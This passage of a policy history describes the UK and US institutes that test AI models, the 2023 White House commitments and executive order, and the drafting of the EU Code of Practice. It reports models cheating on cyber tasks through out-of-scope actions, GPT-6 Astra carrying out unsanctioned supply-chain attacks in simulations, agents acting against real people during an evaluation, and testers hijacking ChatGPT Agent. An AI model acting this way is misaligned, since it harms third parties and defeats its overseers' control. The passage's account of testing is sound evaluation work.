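At the Lords committee, Baroness Harding pointed out that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and said Hogarth seemed to be building a team from a single discipline. She contrasted it with the inquiry, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, that prepared the way for British law on embryo research. Hogarth answered that he was only 11 weeks in and that more board members would follow. He argued that Stokes-Lampard brought a view from everyday medicine, that the team already combined AI researchers with security experts, and that a start-up that tries to do everything at once usually does nothing.

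Later appointments met part of this criticism, since Summerfield, a neuroscientist, took charge of research on societal impacts. They did less to broaden the outlook, because ARC Evals, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research all concentrate on severe risks from advanced AI, and people who choose such work tend to share assumptions about what is dangerous. Hogarth replied that cyber and biological threats were the most urgent and that other subjects would come later. That order is reasonable for a small team, but it left the same kind of people to decide when to take up the other subjects.

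Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, supported the taskforce at the same hearing. However, he said that a central group of specialists absorbs expertise quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of the organisation. Ben Brooks, whose company Stability AI stood to benefit, wanted more support for openly available models and less attention to a few firms in the San Francisco Bay Area.

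Critics also worry that a testing team full of former lab employees will go easy on the labs. According to TIME's account of the institute, officials asked early on for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. The government dropped the request after deciding it could run its tests without the weights, and officials concluded that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than confronting them. TIME attributes this caution to the government's dependence on voluntary access, which would have constrained a team of any background, and does not report that a former employee softened a finding.

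Hogarth responded to the general worry by arguing that a government without its own experts would have to let companies evaluate their own models. This is a good argument for hiring people who understand frontier models, most of whom worked at frontier companies in 2023, but it is a weaker answer to concerns about where they go next. DSIT applied the standard rules on jobs after government to taskforce appointments, but such rules cannot stop a tester from thinking about a future employer. The industry's reasons for supporting the institute are also unclear. The trade association techUK had asked for the extra money in the 2026 Budget, according to its *Budget Bytes*. Companies may want a competent tester, or they may prefer one with no power to give them orders.

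### What another government could copy

Some of the conditions in 2023 would be hard to reproduce. ChatGPT was months old, the heads of the leading companies were eager to appear cooperative, and Britain could offer researchers a place in the first team of its kind. Google DeepMind is based in London, and Oxford and Cambridge are nearby. Sunak was personally interested in AI risk, and as prime minister he could direct the departments involved.

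The summit on 1 and 2 November also created a deadline. The team's total experience tripled in the seven weeks before the second progress report, then rose by only 12% between November and January. This is consistent with the deadline speeding up hiring, although Hogarth said the team had used the period after the summit to consolidate, and Krueger's departure would have lowered the total. But the institute announced Irving's appointment three months after the summit. A potential recruit had told Hogarth the previous July that he might never get someone like Irving. Once a few respected researchers had joined, others seem to have needed less persuasion. The institute also kept growing after Sunak lost office, so his interest mattered more for starting it than for sustaining it.

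Other parts of the approach depend less on luck. A government can hire one technically able adviser before it recruits a team, which would help when managers cannot judge AI specialists, as has been a problem in the US. It can pair an outside chair with an experienced civil servant, let professors keep their university posts, bring in partner organisations for specialist work, and agree in advance how to handle a recruit's shares. It can also open an office near where the researchers live.

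Other countries are already looking at the British institute as a model, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article in The Star. They have only one case to learn from, and the money, political backing, deadline and first hires all arrived within a few months, so nobody can say with confidence which mattered most. A government that copied the pay allowances and secondments but gave its team no access to models or computing power would probably struggle to attract similar researchers.

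## What government testing of AI models can change

Government testers can examine an unreleased model only if its developer supplies it. No British or US federal law requires developers to do this, so the testing units rely on voluntary agreements.

### The US centre and its access agreements

The Biden administration set up the US centre inside NIST after its October 2023 executive order on AI, to develop tests and guidelines for advanced models. In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers, and had founded the research group that ARC Evals grew out of. His job was to design and run tests of capabilities that bear on national security, and to advise on reducing the risks. Some NIST staff reportedly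 objected to his appointment.

On 29 August 2024 the centre announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. They gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The centre also planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements. By the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The agreements were not legally binding, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

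Christiano's contribution to the agreements is hard to establish. The announcement quotes only the centre's director, Elizabeth Kelly. The companies had already made voluntary commitments to the White House, so they might well have signed without him.

The agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, under President Trump. By then the centre had renegotiated its older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. NIST says the agreements allow testing in classified settings and that experts from other agencies can take part.

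### A test from start to finish

The company's consent matters most at the beginning and end of a test. Officials have more freedom in between, once they have the model.

| Stage | What officials decide | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | What to ask for | Whether to sign, and whether to go on supplying models |
| Delivery | Which tests to prepare | Which version to send, how early, and with which safeguards switched off |
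| Capability tests | The tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring | Very little |
| Safeguard tests | How to attack the safeguards | How much to reveal about the way they work |
| Private report | The findings and recommendations | Whether to accept them |
| Fixes | Whether to test again, if the company offers a new version | What to fix, and when |
| Publication | What to publish, within any promise of confidentiality | What to say in its own safety documents |
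| Release | Nothing, under the agreements | Whether and when to release |

Testers often ask for more access than customers get. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with the protections removed, according to CyberScoop. VentureBeat reported that the institute could also see the internal reasoning of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software for its user. Testers also need the complete product to see how hard its safeguards are to bypass.

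In the cyber tests, the simpler tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Harder tests use a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack in many connected steps. Testers also decide how many tokens (word fragments) the model may process on each attempt, and a larger allowance usually raises the score.

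In a safeguard test, specialists look for requests or tricks that make a model give dangerous help despite its protections. According to the UK government, the safeguards of every system that UK AISI had tested by late 2025 could still be bypassed in some way, although they were improving.

American officials who want to stop a model's release need powers outside the testing agreements, such as export controls. President Trump's June 2026 order on early access to models expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

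### Findings that led to fixes

The best-documented fix by a company concerns ChatGPT Agent. In 2025 the US centre found weaknesses in it that OpenAI's engineers at first considered useless to an attacker because of other protections. The testers then combined the weaknesses with a known method of hijacking AI agents and took over another user's agent in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Since its own engineers had dismissed the weaknesses, the company would probably not have acted so quickly without the government's testers.

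Credit for the work on biological misuse is harder to assign. Between May and August 2025, UK AISI helped OpenAI test and improve the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI also chose 16 biosafety researchers, who submitted 110 attempted attacks on ChatGPT Agent, 16 of which exceeded the company's risk thresholds. VentureBeat reported that engineers used the findings to make fixes before launch, but some of these fixes would have happened without a government tester.

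Anthropic made changes too. Both companies have described concrete security improvements that followed from the two institutes' research and evaluations, according to NIST.

### Two delays in June 2026

Officials also delayed two releases in the summer of 2026, but in neither case has anyone shown that a government test was the reason.

In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by switching off both models for all customers. Officials worried about a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for cyberattacks. Amazon and five other companies had found this workaround while testing the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed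 written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Anthropic then added a classifier, a program that detects and blocks dangerous requests, and restored global access to Fable 5 on 30 June, about two weeks after the restrictions began (Fortune, 2026). The US centre tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Officials had legal authority in this case and a company changed a safeguard, but the authority came from export law, and other companies made the discovery.

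A White House request delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two offices asked the company to limit the model at first to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios' source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The US centre ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company announced a general release for 9 July, two weeks after news of the request.

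A source described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official denied it, saying that no permission was needed and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI had gone along with the delay but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default" (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). Without published results from the centre, outsiders cannot tell whether its tests shortened, lengthened or had no effect on the delay.

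### Findings that were only published

UK AISI's best-known results of 2026 come from a simulated attack on a company's network. Testers give the model access to the network and tell it to attack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to carry it out.

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the multi-step test, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

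The range is easier to attack than a real network because it has no active defenders and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside them. It could not say how the model would do against good defences.

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, but the newer version also completed a second range, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. A government test of a model can evidently go out of date when the developer releases a new version under the same name.

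The tests also go out of date. UK AISI estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026, every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved nearly all of them, so the institute could no longer measure the models' limit.

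Cheating makes scores harder to interpret, because testers who look only at the final score may count some cheating runs as skill. UK AISI counts a model as cheating when it takes a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach its goal, and every model it tested on cyber tasks tried to cheat at least sometimes. The rate was 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, the top version of GPT-5.6, and 7.8% for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

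In July UK AISI and the US centre tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had already released to the public. It finished the 32-step range once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 41 tasks that involved turning known software flaws into working attacks, it never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the best models did so on 20 tasks on average.

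The American models ran without safeguards in this comparison, so it measured capability rather than what the public could do with them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The evaluators called the assessment preliminary, partly because the model's hosting limited which tests they could run. TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released the model's weights, so that others could run it on their own computers. The joint finding did not prevent the release, and neither government had an agreement with Moonshot that might have let it influence the decision.

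GPT-6 Astra was already on the market when UK AISI published its main finding about it. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models.

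Both findings can be true, because a model can behave better on ordinary coding tasks and still misbehave more often in other simulations. OpenAI had warned, in a 9 September addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The British result gave customers a reason to take that warning seriously, but there is no public evidence that it changed the release.

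Published findings can still help people other than the developer. UK AISI used its Mythos Preview results to urge organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems, and pointed them to National Cyber Security Centre advice. Nobody has measured how many organisations acted on this.

### The argument over voluntary testing

Dean Ball, a policy writer who joined OSTP soon afterwards, defended the US centre in March 2025, after the new administration came close to dismissing nearly all its staff. In Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, he argued that a government clearly should know whether AI could help determined attackers cause a catastrophe. He also argued that the centre already had skilled staff and agreements with the companies, and that rebuilding these elsewhere would take a lot of work for no gain. Ball saw the centre's lack of regulatory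 powers as an advantage because it removed most of his worries about what such a body might do.

Ball also proposed that the centre publish tools and guidelines for testing AI on realistic tasks, and perhaps pay for some of the tests. A hospital that buys an AI system to update patient records may not know how reliable the system needs to be, and its regulator may not know either, so the rules require long reports instead of measurable results. With these tools, buyers could compare systems and regulators could write more objective rules. A reader who replied to the essay thought a narrower organisation would be more likely to succeed, and preferred to leave most industries to their existing regulators.

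The ChatGPT Agent case supports Ball on the central point, because the testers needed skill and access but no legal power. However, the company had good reason to fix the flaw. A finding that called for an expensive delay would be a harder test of voluntary cooperation.

Voluntary testing can also make a model look approved when no tester had the power to reject it. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5, it announced that researchers from the US centre agreed its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Readers had to take this largely on the company's word, because the White House had reportedly told the centre in June to stop publishing its findings. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter asking the administration to allow publication where possible, on the grounds that open findings help other researchers and developers. Published findings would also let outsiders see what the testers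 had examined and left out.

The testers reply that they do not certify models. UK AISI describes its role as understanding what frontier models can do and exposing risks before they reach the public, and it states in its evaluations what the tests cannot show. NIST similarly says the American agreements give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and encourage companies to improve their products. The testers describe their claims fairly, but they have little control over how a company or a headline writer uses their work.

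Some observers have the opposite worry, that voluntary testing could become compulsory in practice. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine asked whether officials might use early access to extract concessions from developers, especially as the thresholds for review are classified. OpenAI received its request about GPT-5.6 less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced a rival's models off the market, which probably made the request hard to refuse. However, a source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before then.

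Testing can itself cause harm. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation and found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). The institute had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to see what a real attacker could do. It had told them which systems they could attack but not how they could use the internet, and it considers this omission a possible cause, according to OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved. UK AISI disclosed the incident and, on 1 October, described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

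## How White House staff produced the 2023 commitments and executive order

In spring 2023 White House staff had little legal power over how companies built AI models. By the end of October they had obtained public promises from 15 companies and written an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report to the government.

### From a demonstration to a signed order

In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, the director of OSTP, showed President Biden ChatGPT on a laptop in the Oval Office, according to Magzter's *The Behind the Scenes Technowizardry of Arati Prabhakar*, a profile first published in WIRED. On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House, and Biden joined them for part of the meeting. Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI the following month, said in a podcast for the Washington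 AI Network (2024) that the meeting was about the need for voluntary commitments. Staff then worked on the commitments with the companies, which came back in July to announce them.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the commitments on 21 July. Biden said the companies would implement them "immediately", according to The Independent's *Biden says AI leaders committing to building ‘safe, secure and trustworthy’ tech*. Eight more companies signed in September. By then staff were also working on an executive order, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Apple signed in July 2024.

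Biden's science advisory council and his Cabinet each discussed AI at two meetings. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) reported that Biden went through the final text with his aides on the Thursday before the signing, in a meeting planned for 30 minutes that lasted 70. He signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October.

### The people behind the text

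Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, oversaw national AI policy, according to Tech Policy Press's *Bruce Reed*. Buchanan worked in the chief of staff's office, which could hurry other departments along. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a think-tank interview, he said that government moves much faster when the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, cares about something.

Prabhakar's office, OSTP, had done some of the groundwork before ChatGPT appeared. Alondra Nelson and her team there had led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding paper on how to protect the public when AI is used. Buchanan described the executive order as a narrower, more concrete version of much of the Blueprint's vision. He also called Elizabeth Kelly, who later directed the US centre, a key partner in producing the order.

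Former President Barack Obama also helped draft the policy, according to aides interviewed for *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023). TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, relayed an NBC News report that he stayed in touch with Zients, Reed and the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and helped prepare the companies to sign.

Credit for particular clauses is much less clear. Most of the detail comes from officials describing their own work or their president's, and they had reasons to present both favorably.

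### What the companies promised

The first of the eight commitments was to red-team new models, which means having specialists attack a model to find dangerous behaviour. Some of the testers had to come from outside the company, and the tests had to cover biological, chemical and cyber threats, a model's ability to control other systems, and harms to society such as bias. Many AI companies already did some red-teaming, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), so the main new elements were the outside testers and the range of risks.

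The companies also agreed to share information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They would protect unreleased model weights against hackers and dishonest staff, partly by limiting who had access. They would also develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images.

The other four commitments were to reward outsiders who report flaws, publish reports on each model's capabilities and limits, research risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. Buchanan stressed that the reports would be public and that companies did not have to send them to the White House first.

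The terms of the commitments weakened them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore have kept its commitments without changing the products it was already selling. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best one, which made more sense for companies well behind the leaders. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, and they carried no penalties.

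### Why promises came first

Staff lacked the power to demand most of these things. Buchanan said in 2024 that the government had no authority to make companies watermark content or publicly disclose what data they had trained on. He said that how much it could compel was ultimately a question for Congress, which in 2023 was still early in its debate over AI safeguards. Companies could start on a promise at once, without waiting for a vote or a formal rule.

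Prabhakar did not think promises would be enough. She said in Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be* (2023) that competition limits how far a company can go, whatever its intentions, and that both the executive branch and Congress had to do their part. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the think tank's Paul Scharre called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules.

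The commitments also gave staff an agreed text to reuse. On the day Biden signed the order, the G7 governments released a code of conduct for AI developers that, according to Buchanan, drew heavily on the American commitments. But the White House itself had announced the commitments, and Wang and colleagues warn that a public pledge can give the same false reassurance as voluntary testing.

### The order and its compute threshold

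The order covered much more than the safety of frontier models. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) reports that it gave more than 50 federal bodies over 100 tasks, on matters including healthcare, hiring, housing and national security. The deadlines ran from 90 to 365 days, with the earliest for safety and security.

The executive order's main technical requirement was reporting. A company that was training a large enough model, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training and how it protected the process from intruders. It also had to report who held the model's weights, how they were guarding them, and the results of red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their clusters' location and computing power.

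The order defined "large enough" by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) set the threshold at 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA or proteins. These thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The biological threshold was lower because a small specialised model might help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and the general threshold would have missed it.

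A standard approximation gives the training compute of a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published the figures. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

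6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is 38% of the general threshold, so Meta would not have had to report it on that basis. A model of the same size would have crossed the threshold after training on about 41 trillion tokens. A hypothetical protein model with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens would need only 1.2 × 10^23 operations, about 300 times fewer than Llama needed, but its developer would have had to report it.

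Compute is a practical trigger because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and officials don't have to judge whether an unfinished model is dangerous. But compute is a crude measure of danger, because better training methods let developers get the same ability from fewer operations. As methods improve, a fixed threshold misses a growing number of capable models, while growing budgets push more models over it.

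### Stretching a wartime law

The drafters used the Defense Production Act to make companies report. Michigan Public (2023) described it as a Korean War-era law that expands presidential powers, especially in national security. Presidents mostly use it to put defence orders ahead of civilian ones or to increase the supply of scarce goods. The reporting duty relied on another power in the Act, which lets officials collect information from companies to judge whether American industry can meet the country's defence needs.

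Officials normally use such surveys to find out whether an industry can supply what the military needs, but the order asked for continuing reports on the safety of commercial products, including ones the military might never buy. Critics argued that the president was using a defence production law to begin regulating a civilian technology that Congress had chosen not to regulate. In March 2024 a Republican-led House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI".

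The administration argued that the government was asking only for information. Buchanan said the order "doesn't limit what they can develop", and companies did not need permission to release a model. Officials could also argue that a model capable of helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks bears directly on defence. That seems a reasonable case for using the act to collect the results of weapons-related tests, but a weaker one for using it to supervise AI safety in general. Yet Buchanan spoke of using it to make sure companies were "actually doing the safety tests". No court settled the question while the order was in force.

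### How much the agencies carried out

Karen Kornbluh, the principal deputy chief technology officer, led implementation of the order, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Amb. Karen Kornbluh*. By June 2024, about 30 large agencies had each appointed a chief AI officer, and the health department had produced guidance on discrimination by algorithms. In December 2024, Buchanan said that agencies had completed all of the order's tasks on time.

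Buchanan was one of the people responsible for the work his figure describes, and at least one item in it depends on how one counts. In June he said that his team could not miss the 26 July deadline for a national security memorandum on AI. Biden signed it in late October. The order had asked officials to submit a proposed memorandum to the president, so they could have met the deadline with a draft. Many other tasks also ended in a report, a plan or an appointment, which agencies can deliver on time without changing what any company does.

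The reporting duty took longer. After a pilot survey in early 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule in September, more than ten months after the order. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, and owners of the largest computing clusters, would have had to report every quarter. The bureau's questions were to build on the US centre's guidance, so technical staff elsewhere in the department would have shaped what the bureau could demand.

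The bureau had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Counsel Stack). Companies had supplied some information through the earlier survey, but regular reporting under a permanent rule never began. The bureau might have finished the rule if it had started earlier, though a new administration could still have moved to repeal it.

### How the companies scored

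The voluntary commitments outlasted the order, since nobody formally withdrew them. Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for answers in what each of the 16 signatories had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

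| Signed | Companies and scores | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The overall average was 53%. (The paper's text gives Adobe 36.7%, but its averages only work if Adobe scored 50%.)

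Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and only Anthropic described a programme for insider threats. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which is surprising because such rewards only work if companies advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because of their 2024 agreements with the US centre. They were also the only two to red-team for every listed risk.

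Watermarking had the highest average, 92%, but half the companies made no audio or image models and so had nothing to watermark. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84%. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may have excellent security but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves, and apart from public reports on their models, the companies had not promised to publish proof. Some commitments were also very vague. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its services prevents the detection of some abuse. The companies had very different businesses, so a low score on model weights means less for a firm that mostly uses other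 companies' models.

The scores do not show what the White House changed, because OpenAI might have scored 83% without White House involvement. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven companies did better because their existing practices already matched the commitments. They recommend that future signatories report after six months on what they have done, partly so that outsiders can tell new behaviour from old. White House staff could have asked for this in 2023, and it would have taken the companies very little effort.

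### Alarm, the president, the companies and the staff

Public alarm best explains the timing. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Surveys showed that most Americans wanted regulation, according to *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (Keegan, 2023). But public alarm did not determine the policy, since the open letter called for a pause and the staff instead produced promises, tests and reports. Labour and civil rights groups were pressing other concerns, which help to explain why the order said so much about discrimination and workers.

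Biden's interest seems to have set the pace. Zients recalled him saying that "we can't move at a normal government pace", and Reed described him as impressed and alarmed after seeing fake images of himself and of his dog. The short deadlines and the overrunning final meeting are better evidence than these flattering stories, which aides told a year before an election. Biden had little time to spare that week because he was also dealing with the Israel-Hamas war and a mass shooting in Maine.

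Much of the voluntary text reflects what the companies wanted. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had urged Congress in May to regulate AI. The leading companies had already adopted some of the practices they promised, and the July text did not cover any of the models they were selling at the time. The text set few, if any, penalties for breaking the commitments. The companies appear to have had less influence on the order, since it required them to give the government detailed information that they had not previously had to provide.

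Staff expertise probably mattered most for the compute threshold. Buchanan told ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he and a few colleagues arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced that computing power was important. Before ChatGPT existed, they had persuaded Sullivan and Biden to act on that belief by restricting chip exports. A less specialised staff could still have got promises from willing companies, but might well have defined the most powerful models by their uses or the developer's size. This is an inference from the staff's earlier beliefs, and an early draft showing who proposed the threshold would be much better evidence.

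## How independent experts drafted the EU Code of Practice

In 2023 White House staff had to ask companies for promises because Congress had passed no law on frontier models. The European Union had a law, the AI Act, in force from August 2024, but only a few of its articles dealt with general-purpose models. The European Commission appointed 13 outside experts to work out what those articles required of companies in practice. It published their text, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, on 10 July 2025.

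### What the AI Act left open

The duties fall on providers, the companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the EU market. Under Article 53, every provider must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork.

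Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act links to the most advanced capabilities and a wide reach in the EU market. Providers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming), assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against intruders and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's executive order. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 took almost four times the European threshold, though well under the American one. A provider can try to show that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold.

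These rules do not specify who should run a company's tests or how many days it has to report an incident. Article 56 therefore requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate a code of practice. According to the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, would judge whether the finished code was adequate. The Commission could then give it general validity across the EU, or write common rules itself if the code fell short.

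Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties it covers apply even to companies that don't sign. Signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Other companies have to demonstrate compliance another way. The law firm UGGC Avocats wrote in *AI Act* (2025) that signatories should benefit from a presumption of compliance. That seems too generous, because the AI Office's call mentioned such a presumption only for European harmonised standards, which are separate from the Code. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* points out that following the Code does not guarantee compliance.

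### Thirteen unpaid experts

The AI Office advertised for chairs and vice-chairs on 30 July 2024, with applications due by 25 August. Applicants needed expertise in at least one of the Code's subjects, the ability to handle comments from a large group of people who disagreed, and free time every week until April 2025. They also had to declare any interest connected with the Code and could have no financial or other interest that might affect their independence. As written, these rules were stricter than Britain's terms for Ian Hogarth, who remained an investor. However, the AI Office said only that it "might" publish the declarations.

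| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| Identifying and assessing systemic risks | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| Technical measures to reduce those risks | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| Risk management inside companies | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

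Oliver leads an AI research institute in Alicante, Peukert is a law professor in Frankfurt, and Samwald studies AI at the Medical University of Vienna. Schaake is a former Dutch member of the European Parliament who moved to Stanford. Bengio and Rajkumar had both helped the British taskforce, and Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so governments were evidently drawing on a small circle of people.

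During the selection, a Euronews commentary (2024) warned that many leading AI safety experts lived outside the EU, and that the AI Office would also have to balance countries, genders and professional backgrounds. The call did not require experts to live in the EU, so the AI Office could appoint Bengio from Montreal and Schaake from California.

The AI Office did not pay the chairs or other participants. An unpaid chair has no fee to lose by displeasing the Commission, but unpaid work favours people whose university or non-profit will keep paying their salary while they draft. The lack of pay also meant that most of the 13 fitted the work around other jobs.

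The chairs' authority was limited in other ways. The AI Office selected them, oversaw the process and chose the contractor that handled logistics. It also wrote the proposal from which Samwald's group was to develop the list of systemic risks. The chairs put their views on future changes to the Code in an appendix of recommendations to the AI Office. The officials who had organised the drafting would also help decide whether the Code was good enough.

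### From consultation to final text

Drafting began with a public consultation that drew almost 430 submissions, according to IEU Monitoring (2024). The participants first met online on 30 September 2024 and eventually numbered about 1,000. They included AI companies, businesses that use those companies' models, academics, rights holders and civil society groups, along with representatives of the member states and international observers.

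In each round, the chairs circulated a draft, the working groups discussed it online, and participants could send written comments, normally within two weeks. The chairs then rewrote the text. The AI Office asked everyone to look for common ground, but a thousand people with opposed interests cannot negotiate sentence by sentence. So the chairs had to choose between incompatible comments, which was probably their greatest source of influence.

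The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December. In the third draft, published in March 2025, the chairs dropped key performance indicators, the measurable targets that outsiders might have used to judge each commitment, and tightened the reporting commitments instead. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained two commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk, compared with ten in the final safety and security chapter.

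The last round took four months. Technology's Legal Edge (2025) notes that the process should have ended in May. Because it ended in July, companies had only 23 days to study the final text before their duties began on 2 August 2025.

### Three provisions of the safety chapter

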